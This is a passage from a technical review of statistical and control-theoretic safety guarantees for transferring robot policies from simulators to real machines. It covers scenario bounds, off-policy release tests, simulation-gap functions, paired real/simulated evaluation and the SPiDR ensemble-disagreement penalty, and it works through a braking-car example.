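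The program alternates between training a policy and testing it. If a test finds failures, the program adds them to the training cases, retrains the policy and starts a new test. If the policy passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process. For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region was 6 times as large as the one a standard mathematical method could certify, and for a drone it was 224 times as large. Policies from four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, all trained with domain randomization, failed the same test, breaking safety limits in 3% to 20% of runs with the cart and 5% to 54% with the drone.

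The 99% confidence level applies to each test separately. A program that tested 20 unsafe policies in turn, each with a 1% chance of passing, would have an 18% chance of accepting one of them. A designer who expects many attempts can keep this probability low by requiring a higher confidence level for each test.

On the hardware, the final policies balanced the pole from three starting positions and flew the drone around a course, even in the wind from a powerful fan. The mathematically certified controller failed to fly the drone in the wind. Policies from the first stage of training had also passed their statistical test, but one could not stabilise the pole, and neither of the two drone policies could complete the course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. Their certificates covered a smaller region of starting states, so these failures do not contradict the statistics.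 But they show that a policy can pass at 1% risk and 99% confidence and still not be ready for a different simulator, let alone a real machine. Curcio and colleagues leave a tighter link between their certificates and real-world guarantees to future work.

### One real environment and an invented distribution

One objection is that the real environment was not drawn from D. In domain randomization, an engineer chooses D, but there is only one real road, and its friction was not sampled from D. Campi and Garatti acknowledge that the probability in their theorem is sometimes the actual chance of each case and sometimes only the "relative importance" that the designer attaches to it. In the second case, a risk of 1% does not measure how often anything happens in the world.

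*PAC-Bayes Control* accepts part of this objection. The researchers call it extremely challenging to specify a distribution over real environments, and their theorem requires only examples drawn from the distribution, not a formula for it. This helps if the examples come from real environments, but in their experiments a program generated the obstacle fields.

The cost of a wrong distribution is easy to calculate if the error has a known limit. Let Q be the distribution of real conditions, and suppose that no set of environments is more than κ times as likely under Q as under D. If F is the set of environments in which the policy fails, then

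Q(F) ≤ κ D(F) ≤ κε.

A 1% risk in the family can therefore become a κ% risk in reality. In the car example, a plan to brake at 12.6 m fails on 0.9% of roads when friction is uniform between 0.4 and 0.9. If winter confines friction to between 0.4 and 0.5, every value in that range becomes five times as likely, and the risk rises to 4.5%.

To keep the real risk at 1%, the designer has to test for a risk of 1%/κ in the family. At 95% confidence with no failures allowed, this requires the following numbers.

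| κ | Risk to establish in the family | Simulators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

More simulation can therefore make up for a moderate error in the distribution, but not for an effect that every simulator omits. If the brakes act at once in every simulator, D gives late brakes a probability of zero, and no finite κ covers a real car whose brakes are late. A designer who suspects the delay could give 1% of the simulators late brakes. κ would then be finite, and about 100 if all the real cars have the fault and the simulated delays match theirs.

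*PAC-Bayes Control* measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of κ, so some rare environments can become much more common. The researchers trained policies mostly on thin obstacles and wanted a guarantee for thicker ones. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.08. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate was 7.0% for an unchanged distribution and 19.7% for any change of that size. The estimated true rate on the thicker obstacles was 8.2%. More environments would tighten the second bound only up to a point, because part of the added margin depends on the divergence and not on N. The researchers knew the divergence because they had written both distributions. For an unmodelled effect, the divergence is infinite, as is κ.

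The bound also doesn't help when there is a single real environment, even one within the tested range. Q then gives all its probability to one exact friction value, while D spreads its probability over a continuous range and gives that value none, so again there is no κ. If D is instead a list of 50 equally likely simulators and the real system is certainly one of them, κ is 50. The bound κε is then below 100% only if the policy fails in fewer than one simulator in 50, which means in none, so the designer still has to check the whole list and gains nothing from the statistics.

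A defender can answer that Q expresses the designer's beliefs about the one real road, rather than a physical lottery. A 1% risk then means a 1% degree of belief that the policy will fail. This is a reasonable basis for many engineering decisions, but the figure is only as reliable as those beliefs. A colleague who thought late brakes were quite likely would calculate a much higher risk from the same simulator results.

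### Fleets, sites and patients

The objection is much weaker when there really is a population. Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots at 5,000 sites. It can pick 299 sites at random, measure the slopes and surfaces at each, and build a simulator of each one. D is then the actual list of sites rather than an invented distribution. If the policy passes in all 299 simulators, and each simulator correctly shows whether the policy is safe at its site, the company can be 95% confident that the policy is unsafe at no more than 50 sites. The number of unsafe sites is the relevant quantity for a company deciding whether to launch the service or a regulator deciding whether to approve it.

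Each simulator must give the right verdict because random sampling cannot correct an error that all the simulators share. If the robots' brakes act late and none of the 299 simulators includes the delay, all 299 passes may be wrong. The statistics account for differences between sites, but the accuracy of each simulator needs separate evidence.

One way to avoid the problem is to sample real environments directly. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that each draw could be a day of flying the drone outside in new weather. Their proof needs only recorded runs, so it holds without a simulator. But nobody could fly a real drone up to a million times in each day's weather, as they did in simulation, and fewer runs would widen the intervals and lower the certified level.

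The draws also have to be independent. If the company surveys only 10 sites and makes 30 simulators of each by varying the parameters slightly, it has 300 simulators but only 10 independent draws from the population. At 95% confidence, 10 independent passes bound the risk at 26%, whereas 300 would bound it at 1%. Medical device makers face the same difficulty with patients. A sample from one hospital may leave out whole groups who will use the device, and virtual patients modelled on that sample will leave them out too.

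## The view that real measurements are needed and simulators reduce how many

A company that has to check each simulator against its real site could instead measure how the policy performs there. On this view, the real dynamics can stay unknown, and no simulator has to reproduce them, even approximately. The designer needs a sample of real runs, and simulators reduce how large it must be. *Physical AI* examines how many simulated runs one real run is worth.

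Supporters of this view accept the sceptic's argument and give up the zero-shot guarantee. They still need a linking assumption, but only the modest one that future runs will come from the same environment as the measured ones. The delay in the car's brakes is no longer a modelling error, because every real stop includes it.

The simplest method is to try the new policy in real runs and count collisions, as the designer counted failures in simulators. But if the policy is unsafe, the test itself causes damage. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by judging the new policy from the runs of an old policy that is already working safely.

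### Predicting a new policy's cost from old runs

Suppose the car's present policy randomly brakes early or late on each approach. The cost is 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise. A new policy would brake late more often.

| Choice | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Real near-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 1% |
| Brake late | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 10% |

The old policy has a near miss in 2.8% of runs. To predict the new policy's rate, the designer weights each old run by the new policy's probability of the chosen action divided by the old policy's. The expected result is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 5.5%. This is exactly the new policy's rate, although the new policy has never driven the car. The weights depend only on the two policies, so the calculation needs no model of the road or the brakes.

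In a run with many steps, the weight on each cost is the product of the weights of all the actions so far. Such products can explode. Ten actions in a row with a weight of 2.5 give a product of more than 9,500, and one run would then dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the product at a level ρ_max and compute, for each recorded run,

X = Σ γᵗ · min(ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ, ρ_max) · cₜ,

where ρₜ is the weight of the action at step t and the sum covers the first H steps. They also train each new policy with a penalty for departing from the old one, which keeps the weights near 1.

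### A bound that is valid at every sample size

The average of X over the recorded runs is only an estimate, so the designer needs an upper bound on its true mean. The bound comes from an imaginary bet against the claim that the true mean is m. Let Y be X divided by its largest possible value. The capital starts at 1, and after the nth run it becomes

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ · (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ)),

where the stake λₙ may depend on earlier runs but not on the present one. Low costs increase the capital. If the true mean is m, the bet is fair and the capital stays at 1 on average, so by a 1939 result of Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the true mean is higher than m, the bet loses money on average.

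The designer sets m to correspond to the cost limit and releases the new policy once the capital reaches 1/α, which is about 53 for α = 1.875%. Since Ville's result covers the whole history of the bet, the designer may check the capital after every run and stop at any time, which a test with a fixed sample size doesn't allow.

The guarantee rests on four stated assumptions.

1. No step costs more than a known maximum. This also limits what can happen after step H. With a maximum of 1 and γ = 0.99, everything after 1,000 steps adds at most 0.004 to the cost, and the test includes this amount.
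2. The product of the weights never exceeds ρ_max. If it does, the cap removes some of the cost and the test becomes too lenient. The old policy must also sometimes take every action that the new one might take, because otherwise the recordings say nothing about that action.
3. Nobody trains or chooses the new policy using the current policy's recordings or test results. Engineers therefore can't use the latest real data to repair the simulator and then test on the same data. They may use recordings of earlier policies.
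4. The first policy is safe, either by construction or because it has passed a test on its own runs.

The proof also treats the runs as independent, with starting states drawn from a fixed distribution and dynamics that do not change.

### One allowance for endless updates

A company that keeps improving its policy will repeat this test, and the chances of a wrong release add up. If each test allowed a 1% chance, the upper bound on the total would reach 100% after a hundred tests. Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total allowance α for all releases and divide it into fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1.

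With a total of 7.5%, the first test's share is 3.75% and the fiftieth's is 0.003%. The amount of data a test needs depends on the logarithm of 1/α, where α is its share, so the fiftieth test needs only about three times as much data as the first.

Two changes reduce the number of real runs needed. After a refusal, the designer can test the next candidate on the runs already collected, provided that each test's share of the allowed error probability was fixed before collecting them. After a release, that test's share can be added to later tests. This reuse is valid because the share covers only the risk of a wrong release. If the released policy is safe, the share is still available, and if it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later failures don't add to the total, which counts only the first. Over a long series of releases, the level of each test settles at about 4.8% instead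 of falling towards zero.

The probability that any released policy ever exceeds the limit is then at most α plus the chance that the first policy was unsafe. Earlier tests of this kind covered one decision at a time, or their guarantee held only until the first release.

### What a poor simulator costs

The test uses no simulated results, so a bad simulator cannot make a candidate pass. It can still produce unsafe candidates, which the test will probably reject, or safe candidates close to the limit, which take longer to approve.

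Let s be the slack, the distance between a candidate's real cost and the limit, after the allowance for the tail of the run. Let Γ be the largest possible value of X minus the limit, again with that allowance. Tangri and Calliess prove that the average number of real runs before release is at least

2 ln(1/α) · Γ/s.

A second lower bound grows with the variance of X divided by s². Halving the slack therefore at least doubles the first bound and can quadruple the second if the variance is large.

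The first formula requires many runs in their running benchmark, where the cost limit is 5 and X can reach 272. For the first candidate, α is 1.875%, so even a candidate that never incurs a cost needs about 425 runs on average, and one with a real cost of 4 needs more than 2,100.

They also give a lower limit on the slack in terms of the simulator's error, but it is very pessimistic. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, suppose the real and simulated probabilities of any next state differ by at most 0.001. The real cost could then exceed the simulated cost by up to 9.9, nearly twice the cost limit of 5. A designer who relied on this calculation would have to reject every policy. The release test could still approve one, because it measures the cost instead of assuming the worst case.

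### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tried their method on three standard tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

| Task | What costs 1 per step | Limit | How "reality" differs from the simulator | Average real steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | motors 10–30% stronger, less mass and damping | 9.57 million |
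| PointGoal | entering a hazard | 8 | motors 10–30% stronger, 10–35% less damping, commands act one step late | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | standing on ice | 1.4 | moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 0.80 million |

The total allowed failure probability was 10%, of which 2.5% was for the first policy. In all three tasks the method stayed within that bound and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A release test from 2015 was also safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. The algorithm by As and colleagues trained without real data. It was safe after its penalty was tuned for each environment, but it earned less reward.

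The "real" environment in all three tasks was another simulator, so the experiments test the statistics only under a known gap, including a delay that the training simulator lacked. The amount of data is also large for hardware. Ten million steps take 46 hours of driving at 60 steps per second, the rate of the race car that Vignola and colleagues used. And 20 repetitions are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate, since even no failures would be compatible with a true rate of 14% at 95% confidence.

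The assumption that the average capped weight is 1 did not hold. The averages were 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the test could understate the cost by as much as 20, four times the limit. An error that large would require all the missing weight to fall on costly steps, which is unlikely, and separate measurements of the true costs showed no excess of failures. But the good result for the running task is an experimental finding, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

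Before tests of this kind, robots usually had to try the candidate policies themselves. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first built a large collection of policies in simulation and gave each a safety score equal to its worst result over a range of simulated conditions. The real robot then tried policies one at a time. After each trial, a statistical model updated its prediction of how the simulated scores carry over to reality, and the robot considered only policies whose predicted safety, less a margin for uncertainty, was above the limit. The robot found good policies within minutes. The method reduces safety violations but cannot rule them out, because the model can be wrong about a policy the robot has not yet tried.

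### Measuring the gap for each state and action

Real data can also measure the model's errors, so that a designer can plan for them. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) computes a gap function γ(x, u), which is unrelated to the discount factor. For every state x and action u, the true next state must lie within γ(x, u) of the state that a simple mathematical model predicts. The method has four steps.

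1. Cover the range of states with a grid, so that every state is within ε of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, apply every possible action once in the model and once in the true system, and record the difference between the next states.
3. Fit a formula, such as a quadratic in x and u, that is at least as large as every recorded difference, and make its highest value as small as possible.
4. Add Lε, where L limits how fast the difference and the formula can change between grid points.

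The designer then gives the model and the gap function to a standard method for robust control, which treats the gap as a disturbance of known size. This is the covering argument from the friction example, applied to the states of one system instead of a family of simulators. With a gap function instead of a single number, the controller has to be cautious only where the model is poor.

In the pendulum test, a controller designed with the gap function kept the pendulum within its permitted range, while one designed without it did not. However, using the gap function left a smaller set of starting states from which the controller could guarantee safety. A finer grid tightened the bound. When ε fell from 0.011 to 0.0022, the largest gap in the pendulum's speed fell from 0.203 to 0.056.

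These tests used a physics simulator as the true system, PyBullet for the pendulum and Gazebo for a small wheeled robot. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore measured the gap between two models, and they assume that physics simulators like these closely match reality. Repeating the work on hardware would be hard. For the pendulum, a square grid with ε = 0.0022 has about 41,000 states, and testing 25 torques at each would take about a million measurements, each starting from a precisely set angle and speed.

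They call the guarantee 100% correct, but it relies on L, which an algorithm estimates from data. Finitely many measurements cannot rule out a sharp change between grid points, and the same problem applies to the norm in the earlier theorems.

The guarantee also failed when the simulator included noise. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, by the same researchers, reports that the earlier controller sent the wheeled robot into an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting point. The new gap function bounds the error in the average next state. The researchers estimate that average by repeating each measurement many times, and they add an allowance δ for sampling error. If the variance of the next state is at most M, the chance that N repetitions miss the true average by more than δ is at most M/(δ²N), so halving δ takes four times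 as many repetitions.

This calculation applies to one state and action at a time. A controller visits many such pairs, and the bound must hold at all of them at once, which is less likely than holding at one. The controller also needs a separate allowance for scatter around the average.

### Models that contain every measurement

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) apply a related method to a physical robot in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*. They start from a model with uncertain disturbances. Given a starting state and a series of commands, the model predicts a set of possible outputs at each moment, called the reachable set. The model is reachset conformant if every measurement from every test run lies inside the set predicted for that moment.

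A model with huge disturbances would trivially cover the data, so the method searches for the smallest disturbances that cover all of it. For linear systems with fixed dynamics, this search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The designer then looks for a controller that keeps the whole reachable set within the safety limits.

Liu and colleagues applied this to a robot arm with six joints, which received a command every 4 ms. They compared models of different detail by the total size of the reachable sets needed to cover the measurements. For the first joint, the total was 0.0322 for a model of the mechanics alone and 0.0025, about 13 times smaller, for one that added a delay of one step in each direction. The cruder model was still conformant, but only with the delay represented as a large random disturbance.

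The braking car likewise shows that a model can cover every measurement so far and still be wrong at an untested speed. In a harmless test from 5 m/s, the car needs 3.6 m to stop. A model without a delay can cover that result by allowing friction as low as 0.35, far below the true 0.6. From 10 m/s, this model allows for a stop of up to 14.5 m, which safely covers the real 11.5 m. But from 2 m/s, it predicts at most 0.58 m, while the real car needs 0.94 m.

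Liu and colleagues often found that when a model left out too much, the search produced controllers that would have made the real arm unstable, because the test runs had not brought out the missing dynamics. Deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator. Instead, they design a controller, run the robot with it, and check the new measurements against the model. If any fall outside the predicted sets, they add them to the data and start again, stopping when all the measurements from a new run fall inside. This gives good reason to trust the model for runs like those already made, but each new controller has to be run on the robot once before there is any data from it to confirm the model.

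### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

Simulation can also reduce the number of real runs needed to estimate an average, such as a success rate. The designer runs the policy in n real situations, reproduces each in simulation, and simulates k further situations. Suppose the policy succeeds in 60% of the real runs, 70% of the matching simulations and 66% of the further ones. The higher success rate in the matching simulations suggests that the real test situations were a little easier than usual, so a corrected estimate is 60 + (66 − 70) = 56%. Bias in the simulator doesn't bias this estimate, because the correction uses only the difference between simulated results.

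Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the correction by a coefficient that minimises the variance. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ²/n) · (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)),

where σ² is the variance of one real result and ρ is now the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, the last factor becomes 1 − ρ², and the number of real runs needed for the same precision shrinks by that factor. The table shows how many paired runs replace 100 unpaired ones.

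| Correlation | Unlimited simulation | 1,000 further simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.72 | 48 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 77 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

A thousand simulations give nearly the full benefit. After that, only a simulator that better predicts which situations are hard can further reduce the number of real measurements needed. Luo and colleagues also train a program to predict real results from simulated ones and from features of the situation. This can raise the correlation between predicted and real results, but the pairs of simulated and real results used for training can't be used again in the estimate.

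*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested pairing on a real robot arm. The robot had to pick up objects and put them down, with partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. There were about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and each estimate used 60 paired trials.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
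|---|---|---|
| Trained to move one object, tested on many | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose model, three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

The last two rows concern the same robot, policy and simulator. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position was harder than the others, but it could not predict which objects would cause problems in the easy positions. A correlation therefore depends on the set of tests as well as on the simulator.

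The saving at a correlation of 0.72 is about half of what the formula gives. One reason is that Badithela and colleagues always apply the full correction, as in the 56% example, instead of the best fraction of it. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the full correction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), so it gives no benefit at ρ = 0.5 and doubles the variance at ρ = 0. But using the full correction makes their confidence intervals valid for any number of trials. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, they found that intervals based on the best fraction could miss the true average too often as the number of simulations grew.

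The guarantee requires all the situations to come from one distribution and the real trials to be chosen from them at random. The experiment only approximated this, because the additional simulations used objects from an online library rather than the collection on the table.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for evaluating robots that handle objects, uses the same paired estimator. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that such methods waste the main advantage of simulation, because simulator data grow quickly but the reduction in real measurements does not. They use a varied set of simulators to decide how much weight to give each real measurement. Their estimate is more accurate than a plain average if the weights reduce variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. A simulator can help even if it is a poor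 copy of reality, but every measurement in the estimate still comes from a real trial.

Estimating the correlation between simulated and real results also takes real trials. With 60 pairs and an observed correlation of 0.59, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.73, so simulation could reduce the number of real trials by 16% to 53%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

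### Safe starts, rare harms and changing conditions

The release test requires a safe starting policy, which the designer of a new kind of machine may not have. Defenders can point out that many machines replace something that already works, such as a human driver or an older controller. Where there is nothing to replace, Tangri and Calliess suggest testing the first policy on its own real runs, though nothing guarantees that those runs will be safe. In two of their benchmarks, they trained this policy in simulation under a much stricter limit, 0.5 instead of 5 and 1 instead of 8, and then checked it in 256 "real" runs. But they chose how strict to make the limit by trying policies under the worst conditions that the "real" environment could have. A designer who knew those conditions would already have much of the knowledge that defenders of this view claim not to need.

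An overly cautious first policy does not solve the problem either. For example, a parked car is safe, but its recordings contain no braking, so they cannot show that a policy that drives is safe to release.

Rare harms are a more serious problem. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 runs, and the car makes one braking decision per run. With the cap and error level of the benchmarks, the release test needs about 216,000 old runs on average, even if the new policy never crashes. Testing the new policy directly takes 29,956 runs without a collision for 95% confidence. Paired simulation helps little. At that collision rate, there is a 90% chance of seeing no collision in 1,000 real runs, and without one the designer can't tell whether the simulator predicts collisions. Luo and colleagues say that validation also has to measure extreme outcomes and target known kinds of failure, which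 their method does not do.

One reply is that fleets collect data quickly. A thousand cars that each make ten runs a day produce 216,000 runs in about three weeks. Another is that designers can record how close each run came to harm instead of whether harm occurred. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a difference between two policies that takes 80 trials to establish from successes and failures took 18 with a continuous score. The distance left in front of the barrier is such a score. It quickly shows which of two policies usually stops earlier, but the average distance can be good even if the car fails to stop in time on a few icy mornings. To estimate a collision rate from distances, the designer also needs an assumption about how often extreme cases occur.

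Finally, the release test assumes fixed dynamics, and Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as a problem for future work. If wear lengthens the brake delay, last year's recordings no longer match how the car behaves. The test is valid at every sample size, but this doesn't protect against such changes, because collecting more runs only helps if they all come from the same system.

The designer can discard old recordings and keep testing, but this requires more real runs. Even fresh data describe the car only up to the last measurement, so a safety guarantee for next month also needs a limit on how fast the brakes can wear. If the delay grows by at most 0.01 s a month, braking 10 cm earlier is enough to offset a month's wear at 10 m/s. The brake supplier may be able to provide that limit from bench tests.

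## Does disagreement among simulators show their distance from reality?

A designer who has no real data and no tests of the machine's parts might still base the size of a safety margin on how much the simulators disagree. If many simulators with different parameters predict nearly the same next state, the real machine may well reach a similar state. If their predictions scatter, the designer has a reason for caution. This reasoning would justify trusting a zero-shot guarantee, but people who reject it want a measurement first.

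As and colleagues built the idea into SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), which they describe as an algorithm "with provable guarantees for safe sim-to-real transfer". Like ordinary domain randomization, SPiDR trains a policy across many simulators, but it adds a penalty wherever the simulators' predictions differ. The proof combines a safety theorem about the distance to reality with a second theorem that relates this distance to disagreement among the simulators.

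### From distance to a safe policy

SPiDR's theory uses the Wasserstein distance. For a given state and action, let X be the next state in a simulator and Y the next state in reality. A coupling is any joint distribution of X and Y that leaves their separate distributions unchanged. The distance is

D_W(p, p⋆)(s, a) = the lowest value, over all couplings, of E‖X − Y‖.

Each coupling is in effect a plan for moving probability from one distribution to the other, and D_W is the smallest average distance moved over all such plans. If both systems are deterministic, D_W is the distance between their next states. If a simulator always predicts a speed of 9 m/s and the real speed is equally likely to be 9 or 10 m/s, D_W is 0.5 m/s.

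As and colleagues prove that

C(π, p⋆) ≤ E[C(π, p_ξ)] + E[γL/(1 − γ) · D_W(p_ξ, p⋆)(s, a)].

Both averages are over simulators p_ξ drawn from the family. The second is also over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, with less weight on later visits. L is the largest change in expected future cost per unit change in the state.

The proof replaces simulated steps with real ones. Each replacement moves the next state by D_W on average under the optimal transport plan, so it changes the expected future cost by at most L · D_W. Summing these changes over the run, with discounting, gives the factor γ/(1 − γ). In the three-state counterexample, the added term is 0.45, exactly the amount by which the unsafe action exceeded its budget.

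The bound suggests an ideal penalty, which makes the cost of each step

c(s, a) + γL/(1 − γ) · max over ξ of D_W(p_ξ, p⋆)(s, a).

Under the safety theorem's three assumptions, a policy that solves the training problem with this penalised cost and budget d satisfies C(π, p⋆) ≤ d.

1. At least one policy keeps the average penalised cost within the budget.
2. Under every policy that responds only to the current state, expected future cost and reward change by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the state. This holds in reality and in every simulator.
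3. At every state and action, the distance between reality and the farthest simulator is finite.

The theorem is correct, but its penalty is larger than necessary. The penalty accumulates over every step of a run, so a per-step penalty of γL · max D_W would be enough. The published penalty is 1/(1 − γ) times that, which is ten times as large when γ = 0.9.

The second assumption rules out costs that jump. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever a joint crosses a limit, an arbitrarily small movement can change the cost by 1, so no finite L exists. The costs in both robot experiments with SPiDR jump in this way, so the theorem does not strictly cover those experiments.

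The main difficulty is that the penalty contains p⋆, so a designer can use the theorem only if they already know the distance.

### Replacing distance with disagreement

SPiDR replaces the unknown distance with the variance of the simulators' predictions. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the next states that n simulators predict from the same state and action. The disagreement is

v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ),

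where j runs over the state variables. At each training step, the program moves the robot forward in one simulator as usual. It also gives the same state and action to n other simulators, computes v and adds λv to the cost. The weight λ sets how cautious the policy has to be.

The disagreement theorem connects v to the distance. With probability at least 1 − α over the simulated draws, for a given state and action,

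max over ξ of D_W(p_ξ, p⋆) ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

This theorem has three assumptions of its own.

1. The real distribution of next states has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε from the average of the simulators' distributions, at every state and action. The same limit applies to each simulator.
2. The set of states is bounded, with diameter R.
3. The predicted next states always lie at an average distance of at least h from their mean, where h is above zero.

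The proof also treats the number of states as finite. It gives C₁ = 2/h and C₂ = 4R/3 + 2h.

The first assumption already limits how far reality can be from the simulators, which is what the designer wanted to find out. This limit appears in the result as C₂ε, a term that As and colleagues call "irreducible model mismatch". The term stays the same however closely the simulators agree.

The third assumption keeps v at or above h², so a large enough λ can make λv exceed any fixed amount, including this term. But how large λ must be depends on ε and L, which are facts about the real system. The two theorems therefore combine into a guarantee only if the designer already has a limit on how wrong the simulators are.

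The minimum spread h is meant to exclude cases in which the simulators' predictions collapse to a single point. As and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild because real systems have process and sensor noise. Noise does create spread, but that spread does not indicate how far the simulators are from reality. A hundred copies of one simulator with random noise would satisfy the assumption, even if that simulator's dynamics were wrong.

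The terms with n are also far too large to be useful. Suppose a robot has four state variables and the designer divides each into ten values, which makes 10,000 states. With eight simulators and α = 0.05, the constants in the proof make √(C₃/n) about 100 times the diameter R. No two states are more than R apart, so a bound this large provides no information. Reducing the term to a tenth of R would take about 80 million simulated draws.

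In slides for the conference, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic". "Heuristic" is a fairer description than "guarantee", but whether the heuristic is good depends on what the simulators leave out.

### Simulators that all lack the brake delay

In the braking example, the brakes act 0.3 s late, so 0.05 s after the command the car is still travelling at 10 m/s. The table shows what three simulators with prompt brakes predict for that moment.

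| Friction in the simulators | Braking | Predicted speeds (m/s) | Variance | Largest error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | full | 9.755, 9.657, 9.559 | 0.0064 | 0.44 |
| 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 | full | 9.711, 9.706, 9.701 | 0.000016 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | gentle, 4 m/s² | 9.800, 9.800, 9.800 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the simulators disagree only about friction. In the second row, the designer has measured the road and narrowed the range of friction values. This reduces the variance by a factor of 400 but the error by only a third, so λ would have to be about 270 times as large to cover the error as before.

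The third row is worse for the method. All three simulated roads have enough grip for gentle braking, so the simulators agree exactly at every step, and the car stops in 12.5 m. A plan to brake gently from 13 m before the barrier is therefore safe in every simulator and carries no penalty. The real car would need 15.5 m, so it would hit the barrier at about 4.5 m/s. Raising λ cannot help, because the disagreement it multiplies is zero.

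The disagreement theorem does not apply here because no simulator predicts that the speed stays at 10 m/s. The divergence from the simulators' average to reality is therefore infinite, as it was for the PAC-Bayes bound. Random noise would make the divergence finite but not small. If the simulators had exactly the right friction and both they and the real car had noise of 0.1 m/s, ε would be at least 4.3. The term C₂ε alone would then be more than five times the diameter of the set of states.

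The value of v depends only on the simulators, so it is the same whether the real brakes act promptly or late. SPiDR varies only the physical parameters that the designer has chosen, whereas functions sampled from a Gaussian process would vary in ways that nobody had listed.

### The race car and the four-legged robot

SPiDR nevertheless did well on real machines. As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car entirely in simulation. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the severity of each collision was measured by the car's kinetic energy on impact. In five real trials, SPiDR stayed within the allowed limit on collision severity, which ordinary domain randomization greatly exceeded. SPiDR also earned more reward because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target.

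The other machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each time step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. SPiDR stayed within the budget over ten trials and completed them all without a fall. The robot walked about as well as it did with ordinary domain randomization. The result held when the researchers used a different learning algorithm.

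RAMU, a rival method for robust learning, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison provides little evidence about disagreement, because RAMU had trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest that it might transfer better if combined with domain randomization. The trials were also few. Ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

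Tests on six simulated tasks are more informative. In each task, the test simulator differed from the training simulators. SPiDR met the budget in all six, while ordinary domain randomization met it in none. In one task, a race car trained in simulators that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, and was then tested in one that included these forces and a detailed motor model. Of the four methods tested, only SPiDR stayed within the budget despite this unmodelled effect.

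Defenders can explain this success by noting that some situations magnify errors of any kind. In a task with a pole on a cart, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push decides which way it falls. They also disagreed more under stronger actions. A policy that avoids such situations is safer against errors in friction or mass, and probably against many errors that nobody simulated. For the braking car, the penalty would discourage full braking and favour an earlier, gentler stop, which at least leaves some braking force in reserve.

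As and colleagues also tested simpler ways to add caution. They widened the range of a throttle parameter in the simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, and trained with ordinary domain randomization. The policy still exceeded its budget in the test simulator, which fits the sceptic's argument because no throttle setting reproduces the missing tyre forces.

The SPiDR paper also tested policies on the real car after lowering the budget in simulation to 7.5 and to 0. The real cost fell but stayed above the limit. The paper argues that a uniform margin applies the same caution everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate, while SPiDR concentrates caution where the simulators disagree. But the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the zero budget even in simulation. The failure may therefore reflect the difficulty of training with a zero budget, and it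 does not show that margins are inadequate in general.

The researchers varied the number of simulators in the disagreement calculation from 1 to 128. Costs stayed within budget on all three tasks tested whenever there were at least eight simulators, and adding more had little effect on reward. The researchers also compared the penalty with the actual difference in cost between training and test simulators. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though only barely for a walking humanoid. These checks support the heuristic for the gaps the researchers chose, with a λ that suited those tasks.

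### How the penalty weight was chosen

As and colleagues describe three steps for choosing λ.

1. Record the typical size of v during training.
2. Pick a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost.
3. Run the policy with the largest λ on the real system, then lower λ until the real cost is close to the budget.

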